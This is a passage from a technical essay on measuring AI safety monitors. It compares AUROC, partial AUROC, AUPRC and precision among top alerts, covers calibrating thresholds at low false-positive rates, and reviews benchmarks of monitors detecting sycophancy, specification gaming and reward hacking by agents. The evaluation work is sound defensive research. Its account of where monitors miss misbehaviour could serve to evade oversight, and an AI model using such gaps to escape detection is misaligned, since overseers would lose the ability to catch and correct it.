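B has a clearly higher AUROC than A, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, A catches 60 per cent of misbehaviour and B catches 10 per cent. If 1 session in 100 contains misbehaviour, precision is about 38 per cent for A and 9 per cent for B.

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 6.9 per cent, where both monitors catch 62 per cent of bad sessions. The area between the curves is 0.017 to the left of that point, where A is higher, and 0.123 to the right, where B is higher. B is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate a 10 per cent false-positive rate, because at that rate it catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and A catches 64 per cent. For the company with 100,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean about 10,000 false alerts a day. At a 1 per cent rate, A would catch 12 of the company's 20 bad sessions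 and B would catch 2.

A low AUROC can be just as misleading. Suppose a monitor perfectly recognises one kind of misbehaviour, which makes up a fifth of all positives, and scores everything else at random. Its AUROC is only 0.60, but it can catch 20 per cent of misbehaviour without false alarms. The medical guidance *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly states that no AUROC value is enough to call a clinical model useful, because the measure ignores the harm done by false positives and false negatives.

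Such disagreements arise only when curves cross. If one monitor's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, it has at least as much recall under every cap, and AUROC ranks the two correctly. Davis and Goadrich proved that this monitor also has at least as much precision at every level of recall. On a fixed test set, two monitors with equal recall catch the same number of positives, so the one with the lower false-positive rate raises fewer false alerts and has higher precision. Crossing curves are a practical concern, since Gao measured an AUROC of 0.92 for a monitor that caught no positives at its 5 per cent setting.

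### Measures that weight the top of the ranking

Several other measures give more weight to the highest scores. For monitors A and B they come out as follows at two base rates.

| Measure | A, 1 in 2 | B, 1 in 2 | A, 1 in 100 | B, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.90 | 0.795 | 0.90 |
| Partial AUROC up to 1%, rescaled | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AUPRC | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
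| Precision in the top 1% of sessions | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Best F1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

AUPRC and F1 favour B on a balanced test set and A when misbehaviour is rare, although neither monitor has changed.

**Partial AUROC** is the area under the ROC curve from zero up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over the range, with every false-positive rate in the range weighted equally. It does not depend on the base rate of misbehaviour. It suits a researcher who knows roughly, but not exactly, what limit readers will set on the false-positive rate.

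Partial AUROC can favour the wrong monitor for an operator who works at the upper limit of the false positive range. With a limit of 10 per cent, rescaled partial AUROC is 0.59 for A and 0.46 for B, but B catches far more misbehaviour at a false positive rate of exactly 10 per cent. Recall at the limit is therefore a better measure when the operator's limit is known. ROC₅₀, a related measure for limited review, adds up the true positives found before the fiftieth false positive, so its limit is a number of false alarms instead of a rate.

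Gao tried partial AUROC as a training objective for a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training for false-positive rates up to 10 per cent lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10 per cent setting from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, with fewer false alarms. Anyone selecting probes by AUROC would have missed this improvement. The evidence is weak, though, because Gao had already looked at the test results, and training for a 5 per cent cap lowered recall from 71.9 to 57.4 per cent.

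**AUPRC** is the area under a curve of precision against recall. It is commonly computed as average precision, which is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. For the eight sessions, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.72. Every positive has equal weight, but a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC the most, because it reduces precision at every positive below it and has a larger effect when there are few alerts. AUPRC suits someone who will review cases from the top of the ranking, doesn't know how far down they will go, and wants few false alarms along the way.

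Random scores earn an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) equal to the base rate, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Monitor A's AUPRC of 0.85 on a balanced test set is 1.7 times that baseline, while its 0.24 at a base rate of 1 in 100 is 24 times the baseline. At the company's base rate of 20 in 100,000, monitor A would score about 0.007. AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of misbehaviour are therefore not comparable.

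Davis and Goadrich show that joining two points on a precision-recall curve with a straight line, which is valid for ROC curves, overstates precision. In their example, a classifier finds 5 positives with 5 false alarms at one threshold and 10 positives with 30 false alarms at the next. When it finds 7 positives, it will raise about 15 false alarms, so its precision is 32 per cent, but the straight line gives 40 per cent. The error can be very large when the points are far apart. On a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a curve drawn from a single point had an AUPRC of 0.50 with straight lines and 0.031 with correct interpolation.

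**Recalculated average precision** removes the dependence on the test set's own base rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, replace precision at each threshold with the value it would have at a chosen base rate π₀:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w · FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and π is the base rate in the test set. For a move from a balanced test set to a base rate of 1 in 100, w is 99, so each false positive counts 99 times. At the threshold where A's false-positive rate is 1 per cent, a test set with 1,000 sessions of each kind gives 600 true positives and 10 false positives. The recalculated precision is 600/(600 + 990), which is the 38 per cent above.

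Siblini and colleagues compared the formula with a slower method that repeatedly discards random examples until the test set has the desired base rate. The two methods gave very similar values on a set of credit card transactions, of which 0.17 per cent were fraudulent. The correction also helps track one monitor over time. If both its AUPRC and the rate of misbehaviour fall from one month to the next, the monitor may have become worse or may only have had fewer positives to find. Calculating AUPRC with the same π₀ for both months distinguishes between these explanations.

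Average precision recalculated for a base rate of π₀ is still useful only to an operator whose own base rate is near π₀. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 public datasets, using several measures. The rankings mostly agreed where the classes were fairly balanced, but often disagreed on the four datasets with fewer than 1 per cent positives. On those four, average precision recalculated for a base rate of one half ranked the models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. An operator who is unsure of the base rate can follow their advice to set π₀ to the lowest rate expected, which shows the worst case.

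Abbasi and colleagues use this measure for detectors of hijacked agents. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the AlignmentCheck prompt with an open model scored 0.089, while a simple classifier based on features such as session length scored 0.152. AlignmentCheck nevertheless had the higher AUROC (0.856 against 0.830).

**Precision among the top k alerts** is the share of the k highest-scoring sessions that are positives. Those k sessions count equally, whatever their order, and the rest don't count. Like recall at a fixed number of alerts, it depends on the base rate and the number of sessions, and it suits a team that will review exactly k sessions. On a given test set, the two measures rank monitors the same way if they use the same k, because both count the positives among each monitor's top k sessions.

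The choice of k can change which monitor ranks higher. Among 10,000 sessions with 100 positives, the top 100 contain about 38 positives for A and 9 for B, while the top 1,000 contain about 63 for A and 83 for B. The counts are equal at a k of about 745, so A suits a small team, and B suits a team large enough to review more sessions than that.

**F1** combines the precision and recall of a single threshold:

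F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here FN is the number of misses. The second form shows that F1 gives equal weight to false alerts and misses and leaves out the negatives that the monitor doesn't flag. F1 is not a ranking measure, though researchers often report the best F1 over all thresholds. It suits an operator for whom the two errors are equally harmful, which is unlikely when a miss can do serious damage. A variant, F2, gives a miss four times the weight of a false alert, which may still be far too little.

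F1 changes with the base rate because more negatives produce more false alerts. On a balanced set, B's F1 is highest at the threshold that gives a 10 per cent false-positive rate, which is far too high for most companies. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models' internals, corrects F1 for a chosen base rate the same way Siblini and colleagues correct precision.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by flagging as many cases as there are positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for rare classes, flags the top 0.17 per cent of card transactions because 0.17 per cent are fraudulent. The number of false alerts then equals the number of misses, so precision, recall and F1 all equal precision among the top k, where k is the number of positives. An operator could not apply this rule exactly, because they do not know in advance how many of a day's sessions are bad.

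### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers recommend replacing AUROC with AUPRC whenever positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* repeats this advice, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, says the precision-recall curve is often more informative for skewed data. The usual reason is that the false-positive rate can be low even when false alerts far outnumber correct ones.

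In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while another had an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranking placed over half the positives near the top. Choosing a model by AUROC can therefore mean losing nearly all precision among its first alerts. But an operator who must find 90 per cent of positives may care less about the first alerts, and could reasonably choose the ranking with the higher AUROC.

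Saito and Rehmsmeier, who were concerned with how people read the plots, simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, one of which ranked more positives at the very top. Their score distributions imply that at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, that classifier catches about 32 per cent of positives and the weaker one about 4 per cent. They tested both with 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At 50 per cent recall, the weaker classifier raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so its precision fell from about 75 to 25 per cent. This lowered its precision-recall curve but left its ROC curve unchanged.

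They also retested published tools for finding genes for microRNAs, which are short regulatory molecules. On a set with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates, the tool with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another tool had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. This is good evidence that the choice of measure can change which tool ranks first on real data, and that a precision-recall plot gives a better idea of what share of alerts will be correct. It gives that better idea only if the test set has the same base rate as the monitored traffic. On the balanced sets common in research on monitors, a precision-recall plot would make a tool look as good as a ROC plot does.

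The unchanging ROC curve is also easy to defend. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the case against the curve misinterprets the difference between ROC and precision-recall plots. The simulated classifier was equally good at telling positives from negatives in both tests, and the ROC curve correctly showed this. AUPRC is lower under imbalance because it measures something else, as the medical guidance also notes, not because AUROC is inflated. The large difference between Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers at low false-positive rates was visible at the left edge of their ROC curves, and disappeared only when they summarised each curve by the full area under it.

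The most thorough attack on the usual advice is by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that both measures can be written as averages over thresholds set at the positives' scores:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all sessions flagged)

In the table of eight sessions, the false-positive rates in the three rows for positives are 0, 1/5 and 3/5. Their average is 0.27, and subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC of 0.73. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of sessions that the monitor flags at that threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there lower AUPRC more than those at low thresholds.

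McDermott and colleagues then consider the effect of correcting a single mistake, which they define as a negative ranked directly above a positive. The eight sessions contain two such pairs, one with scores of 0.91 and 0.88 and the other with scores of 0.52 and 0.45. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every such correction adds the same amount to AUROC, while corrections at higher scores add more to AUPRC.

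The proof holds at any base rate, so the rarity of misbehaviour alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC. The choice depends on whether mistakes at high scores are worse than mistakes at low ones. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. The paper most often wrongly cited for the claim was by Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, not that the area under it is the better single number.

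The practical advice in "A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" fits monitors less well. The paper recommends AUROC when a model has no particular use yet, because nobody can say which mistakes matter most, and also when misses are much worse than false alarms. The second recommendation assumes that the user will set a low threshold, as in early screening for cancer. A company may fear misses just as much but have too few reviewers to lower its threshold. If it can handle only a 1 per cent false-positive rate, better ranking of sessions far below that threshold will not help it catch anything. Most likely users of monitors can handle few false positives, and a researcher knows this even when comparing monitors without a particular company in mind, so giving equal weight to every ranking mistake is hard to justify. AUPRC at a realistic base rate is better than AUROC for this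 purpose, but recall at several low false-positive rates is more direct than either.

McDermott and colleagues have another objection to AUPRC that does apply to monitors. When one group of cases has a much higher base rate than another, the correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most tends to be within that group. They prove this for a limiting case in which positives in the other group become extremely rare and that group's scores are accurate probabilities. In simulations with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking of the higher-rate group, and in one version worsened the ranking of the other. Selecting by AUROC improved both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups' base rates were close, and the effect was stronger where they were further apart.

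If a company's coding agents misbehaved five times as often as its email agents, choosing a monitor by AUPRC over all sessions could lead it to pick one that is better at detecting misbehaviour by coding agents but worse at detecting it by email agents. The company can check for this by measuring recall separately for each kind of agent.

AUPRC also doesn't measure how much misbehaviour a monitor can catch under a limit on false alerts. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects both areas because its goal is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false detections below a cap. If an operator requires at least a quarter of alerts to be correct, and 1 session in 100 is bad, A can catch 60 per cent of misbehaviour, while B can catch none because its precision never exceeds about 9 per cent. Recall under such a limit changes with the base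 rate, but it measures what the operator needs to know without averaging over levels of recall that the operator will never use.

### Working down a queue or setting a threshold

Ranking is the right goal when reviewers take finished sessions in order of suspicion and stop when they run out of time. Only the order matters, so a monitor whose scores are all too high or too low does no harm. If the team always reads about the same number of sessions, precision among the top k is the right metric, with k set to that number. If that varies between, say, 50 and 500 a day, the team can average the number of positives found over that range. AUPRC recalculated for the team's base rate is a rougher substitute, because part of it comes from positives too far down the queue for anyone to review.

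A monitor that blocks actions needs its threshold set in advance, so the actual values of its scores matter. AUROC, partial AUROC and AUPRC reflect only the order of the scores. The medical guidance illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the three measures unchanged, but doctors who relied on the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Similarly, a monitor that blocks calls with scores of at least 0.5 would never block anything if an update divided all its scores by 100, though its AUROC would not change. Researchers need to report such a monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold it will actually use.

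Many audit teams need both a threshold to decide which sessions enter the queue and a ranking to decide which ones people read first. Of the company's 1,016 alerts a day at the looser threshold, 16 are correct. A reviewer who read 48 of them at random each day would find fewer than one bad session on average. The 112 highest-scoring alerts, those above the stricter threshold, contain 12 of the 16. If the reviewer picked 48 at random from those 112 instead, the average would rise to about five.

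## How many examples a low false-positive rate needs

The worked examples so far treated a monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates as known. In practice, researchers estimate both from a limited number of labelled sessions, and the estimate of a low false-positive rate depends on the few legitimate sessions with the highest scores.

Suppose a researcher scores 200 legitimate sessions and sets the threshold at the second-highest score. The monitor flags 2 of the 200, so its measured false-positive rate is 1 per cent. The other 198 sessions affect the threshold only by scoring below it. If the researcher repeated this with many fresh samples of 200, the resulting thresholds would have a true false-positive rate of about 1 per cent on average, and the rate would fall between 0.18 and 2.35 per cent nine times in ten. For the company with 100,000 sessions a day, that means between about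 180 and 2,350 false alerts a day.

Recall depends on the threshold. Monitor A from the previous section catches 60 per cent of misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but below that rate its recall falls in proportion to the false-positive rate. It would catch 11 per cent of misbehaviour at the bottom of this range and 61 per cent at the top.

More negatives narrow the range, but a threshold that just meets the false-positive limit on the sample will still often exceed it on new sessions. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them negatives. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5 per cent. Averaging the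 measured rate over five parts of the data did no better.

### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

A researcher who wants more certainty has to choose a stricter threshold. The strictest one available from the sample is the highest score of any negative session, so that the monitor alerts only on sessions that score above it.

Call the budget α, and consider the score that exactly a share α of all legitimate sessions exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all the sampled sessions score below that point. One session does so with probability 1 − α. For m independent sessions,

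probability that the true rate exceeds the budget = (1 − α)ᵐ

For 95 per cent confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.016% | about 18,700 |

The last row is the cap at which half of the company's alerts would be correct. For small budgets, the number of negatives needed is close to 3/α, so a budget one-tenth the size needs about ten times as many. At a budget of 1 per cent, 90 per cent confidence would require 230 negatives and 99 per cent confidence would require 459. Tong and colleagues derive the same formula, but their discussion swaps two examples. They give 45 negatives for a 10 per cent budget at 95 per cent confidence, but that is the number for a 5 per cent budget at 90 per cent confidence.

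The arithmetic also applies to checking a previously chosen threshold. If a monitor flags none of 200 fresh negatives, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at the same level of confidence.

With fewer negatives than the minimum, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample is not strict enough. Gao had only 23 independent negatives in one experiment, and therefore set no threshold there and let the monitor abstain. A monitor that abstains has a false-positive rate of zero only because it never raises an alert.

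### Choosing a threshold from a larger sample

Testing on the minimum number of negatives does not guarantee a useful monitor. With exactly 299 negatives, the legitimate session that the monitor scores as most suspicious sets the threshold, so one unusual session can greatly reduce recall. A larger sample allows a lower threshold.

The order-statistic rule works with the ranks of the scores. Sort the m negative scores from highest to lowest and call the r-th highest Tᵣ. The monitor raises an alert when a new session scores strictly above Tᵣ. Its true false-positive rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of the sampled sessions fall among the top share α of all legitimate scores. Each session falls there with probability α, so the number that do has a binomial distribution:

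probability that the true rate exceeds the budget = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j sessions out of m. With r = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − α)ᵐ. The researcher uses the largest r for which the sum is at most 0.05. The results for a budget of 1 per cent are as follows.

| Negatives | Rank of the threshold | Average true false-positive rate |
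|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% |
| 473 | 2nd | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% |

The top 1 per cent of 1,000 scores starts at the tenth-highest. The rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest instead, so the monitor uses only about half of its false-positive budget on average. The stricter threshold gives operators more confidence that the monitor will stay within that budget, but it also causes the monitor to miss more misbehaviour.

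The rule works for any shape of score distribution, but it assumes that the sampled and future sessions are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the monitor's training data excluded the sampled sessions. The guarantee covers one overall rate. Gao points out that it does not hold simultaneously for every kind of task, or over a series of redeployments that adapt to earlier results.

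A weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares the high-probability approach with one that keeps the false-positive rate within budget only on average over possible calibration sets. If k of n negatives set off an alarm, the second approach requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With no false alarms, 99 negatives satisfy this condition for a false-positive limit of 1 per cent, but the true rate will then exceed 1 per cent about 37 per cent of the time. In the paper's tests on mathematical problems, the monitor caught more incorrect solutions when its threshold controlled the average false-positive rate than when it used high-probability control at the same tolerance. Controlling the average may suit a company that recalibrates many monitors every week, since the errors will tend to even out. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year has no later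 calibrations to offset an error, so it should prefer the stronger guarantee of high-probability control.

### How many positives a recall figure needs

Positives are usually scarcer than negatives, and recall depends entirely on them. Suppose a monitor with a threshold set in advance catches 40 of 50 positives. The best estimate of its recall is 80 per cent, but a monitor with a true recall of 70 per cent could easily have produced the same count. The Wilson interval, a common way to express this, contains every true recall p that satisfies

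|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p̂ is the observed recall and n the number of positives. Here it runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. An exact interval from the binomial distribution is slightly wider, about 66 to 90 per cent.

If the monitor caught 160 of 200 positives, the Wilson interval for its detection rate would be 74 to 85 per cent. If it caught 400 of 500, the interval would be 76 to 83 per cent. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many positives, and few evaluations have that many. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor caught 20 of 38 positives, which gives an exact interval of 36 to 69 per cent. The miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode is based on 52 real cases. These intervals also leave out any error in the threshold. If the threshold was set using 200 negatives, the false-positive rate at which the monitor caught 80 per cent of positives is not known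 precisely.

Comparing two monitors on the same positives can be easier than these widths suggest. Suppose one catches 40 of the 50 and the other catches 35. Their intervals overlap heavily, but the positives that both catch or both miss don't show which monitor is better. If the first catches everything the second does plus five more, they disagree on only those five. If the monitors were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same one only 1 time in 16. If instead the first catches nine that the second misses and the second catches four that the first misses, equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore publish how many positives each monitor caught that the other missed, as well as the two totals.

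### False alarms over many steps

The samples above consist of whole sessions. When a monitor scores each step, every step adds a chance of a false alarm in the task. By Gao's conversion, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per step becomes 40 per cent per task over ten independent steps. If the steps are not independent, the rate per task is lowest when the false alarms fall in the same tasks and highest when no task has more than one.

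A monitor can keep its false-positive rate on a task of 50 independent steps within 1 per cent only if its rate per step is no more than about 0.02 per cent. Showing that a monitor meets this rate takes about 14,900 independent steps, and steps from one task are seldom independent.

Calibrating by task is safer because it remains valid however the alarms cluster within a task. The researcher takes the highest score in each legitimate task and applies the order-statistic rule to these maxima. Keeping the false-positive rate to 1 per cent of tasks then requires 299 tasks. At 50 steps each, they contain 14,950 steps, so this method saves no data. Gao calibrates on maxima of this kind, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* likewise counts a whole output as flagged if any step crosses the threshold. Future tasks need to be about as long as those in the sample. If they grew from 50 to 100 independent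 steps, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per task would become about 2 per cent.

### Tied scores

A monitor may have no threshold that gives the desired false-positive rate, however large the sample. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a language-model judge whose prompt asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and gives four ranges as guidance. If a judge like this scores in tenths, it has only eleven possible scores. Suppose that among 1,000 legitimate sessions it gives three a score of 1.0 and 22 a score of 0.9. Flagging sessions that score 1.0 gives a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, flagging those at or above 0.9 gives 2.5 per cent, and no threshold gives a rate between the two.

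The order-statistic rule includes the word "strictly" because scores can tie. The fifth-highest of these 1,000 scores is 0.9. Flagging every session that scored at least 0.9 would flag 25 sessions, two and a half times the budget. Flagging only sessions that scored above 0.9 keeps the guarantee but uses less of the budget.

*Stemma* (2026), which tests methods for tracing which language model another came from, has a sensible convention for published results. It reports the highest true-positive rate a method reaches at a false-positive rate of no more than 1 per cent, without interpolating. For the judge above, that is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent. A monitor with finer scores could be measured at the full 1 per cent and look better for that reason alone, so a fair comparison also gives each monitor's actual false-positive rate.

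A weighted coin, as described in the previous section, can produce a false-positive rate between those of two neighbouring thresholds. If the judge flagged every session with a score of 1.0 and a random third of those with 0.9, its false-positive rate would be about 1 per cent. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) mentions breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores, which has much the same effect. Either method is acceptable in a comparison of monitors, but harder to defend to a user whose work the monitor blocked at random. A finer score is better where the model offers one, such as the probability of "true" that Abbasi and colleagues read from an open model.

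Interpolating error rates can give badly wrong figures when a classifier's scores take only a few values. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculates the error rates of 21 text-similarity classifiers for agent safety by counting errors directly. The published code had estimated the rates at a given threshold by interpolating linearly between neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve. For one classifier, a single yes-or-no rule about word overlap, interpolation gave a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, but counting found 23 false positives among 1,500 negatives, or 1.5 per cent. Counting changed the false-positive rate of 19 of the 21 classifiers.

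### Positives hidden among the negatives

The easiest way to get thousands of negatives is to take ordinary traffic and assume that all of it is legitimate. A few of those sessions may contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed, and a good monitor will flag them. If a share c of the supposed negatives are really positives,

measured false-positive rate = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

With 0.5 per cent contamination and 80 per cent recall, the second term adds 0.4 percentage points. A true false-positive rate of 1 per cent then appears as about 1.4 per cent, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 0.1 per cent appears as about 0.5 per cent, five times the true value. To get a measured rate of 0.1 per cent, a researcher would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught no more than a fifth of the hidden positives.

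*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with heavier contamination, in which 15 per cent of the supposed negatives are positives. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for true negatives and on 2 for positives. At a threshold of 2.52, the measured false-positive rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate is only about 0.6 per cent and recall is 30 per cent. With clean labels, the threshold for a 5 per cent rate would be 1.64 and recall would be 64 per cent.

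So contamination usually makes a monitor flag too little. Bashari and colleagues found this on nine datasets, and proved that it happens whenever the hidden positives tend to score higher than the negatives. Hidden positives with low scores have the opposite effect, but it is tiny at these levels. If they made up 0.5 per cent of the sample, a measured false-positive rate of 1 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 1.005 per cent.

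Deleting the most suspicious sessions from the sample before setting the threshold makes the threshold too low, because some of them are legitimate sessions that happen to look bad, and those determine the false-positive rate. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed positives. For an agent monitor, this would take a reviewer one or two days at ten minutes a session.

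Correcting the threshold by formula is riskier because it requires an estimate of the contamination. Yao and colleagues show that an estimate that is right on average does not keep the true false-positive rate under its cap with high confidence, because the estimate is sometimes too high and the formula then overcorrects the threshold. They instead ask experts for a lower bound that the contamination almost certainly exceeds.

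### Near-duplicates

The sample sizes above apply only to independent examples. Suppose a generator produces 300 legitimate sessions from 30 templates, changing only the names and dates. If a monitor gives all ten versions of each template the same score, the researcher has only 30 independent examples, enough to certify a false-positive budget of 10 per cent but not 5 per cent.

Most near-duplicates are less alike than that. A standard approximation for groups of k related examples is

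effective number = m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the monitor's errors on two examples from the same group. With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 sessions are worth about 55. The approximation describes how precisely the sample measures a rate, so it is only a rough guide to certifying one.

Real traffic has the same problem when a few customers run the same job every night. A researcher can keep one session from each group, or use the group's highest score, as with the steps of a task. Each group should also appear in only one of the training, calibration and test sets. The synthetic sessions that Abbasi and colleagues use have invented settings, which include a user, a company, contacts and a date. In one of their splits, no setting appears in both training and test data.

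### Extrapolating with a fitted curve

A researcher with 200 negatives may still want to know how a monitor would do at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. One option is to fit a curve to the rates that the sample can measure and extend it. The classical choice is the binormal model, which assumes that, perhaps after some rescaling that keeps their order, the negative scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positive scores one with mean μ and standard deviation σ. At a threshold t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and recall is Φ((μ − t)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Eliminating t gives

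TPR = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(FPR)), with a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ

The whole ROC curve then depends on two numbers, which every score in the sample helps to estimate.

The same kind of assumption can be used to set a threshold. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, assume normally distributed data and calculate the threshold from estimated means and variances, which removes the minimum sample size. They mention a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class whose error rate they would want to cap at 5 per cent. The order-statistic rule would need at least 59.

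This saving depends on the assumption holding in the tail, where there is almost no data to check it. Suppose 99 per cent of legitimate sessions have scores centred on 0, and the other 1 per cent, in which administrators change passwords or delete old data, have scores centred on 3. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution with the overall mean and variance would put the threshold for a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate at 3.26, but the true rate at that threshold is about 0.46 per cent. A sample of 200 would contain two of the administrators' sessions on average, too few to reveal the mistake.

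The choice of curve matters as well. Gao cites work by Staley, Bhatt and Stastny (2026) that models monitors' ROC curves as straight lines in logit space, where each rate x becomes log(x/(1 − x)). For an invented monitor with μ = 2 and σ = 1, a logit line that passes through the binormal curve at false-positive rates of 10 and 30 per cent gives these values for recall:

| False-positive rate | Binormal curve | Logit line |
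|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 93% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 10% | 76% | 76% |
| 1% | 37% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2% |

No test with 50 positives could distinguish the two curves at false-positive rates between 10 and 30 per cent, yet at 0.1 per cent one curve predicts about six times the recall of the other. Gao avoids extrapolation by setting thresholds only at scores that occurred in the sample. That is the right policy for a monitor that someone will rely on. In research, a fitted curve can still roughly indicate which monitors are worth testing on a larger sample, provided the researcher marks where the data end.

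Operators seldom need to extrapolate the false-positive rate. With 100,000 sessions a day, the company would see about 100 legitimate sessions beyond a threshold set for a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, along with up to 20 bad ones that reviewers would have to find and remove. But it has only 20 bad sessions a day, most of them unlabelled, so even with a well-placed threshold it may not be able to estimate recall to within ten percentage points.

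## Benchmarks that compare monitors on prepared test sets

Labelled misbehaviour is scarce in ordinary traffic, so researchers build test sets in which it is common, often about half of all cases, and run several monitors on them. Such a test can show which monitor better distinguishes bad cases from good ones, provided it compares the monitors at the same false-positive rate. Several benchmarks from 2026 do not compare them this way, though their published figures often allow a fairer comparison.

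### Paired cases and two error rates

AutoMonitor-Bench contains 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs. Both samples in a pair respond to the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour, so a monitor can't tell them apart from the request alone. The largest category, with 1,172 samples, covers violations of safety and permission rules, such as harmful answers and insecure code. Another 962 samples cover sycophancy, where a misleading hint pushes a model towards a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues kept such a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint. The remaining 876 cover specification gaming, where a model exploits loopholes.

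Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, and false-positive rates varied about as widely. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Exact figures are available for four of the models with three prompts. One prompt asks only for a verdict, one also requires quoted evidence, and one includes a few labelled examples. Each table cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

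| Monitor | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash has the lowest miss rate and GPT-4o-mini the highest. But GPT-4o-mini also raises the fewest false alarms, so its higher miss rate may only reflect a stricter threshold for flagging. The weighted coin from the section on ranking metrics allows a comparison at the same false-positive rate. If an operator discards one in nine of Gemini's alerts at random, its false-positive rate falls to 32 per cent, the same as GPT-4o-mini's, and its recall falls to 76 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's recall is 64 per cent, so Gemini is the better monitor.

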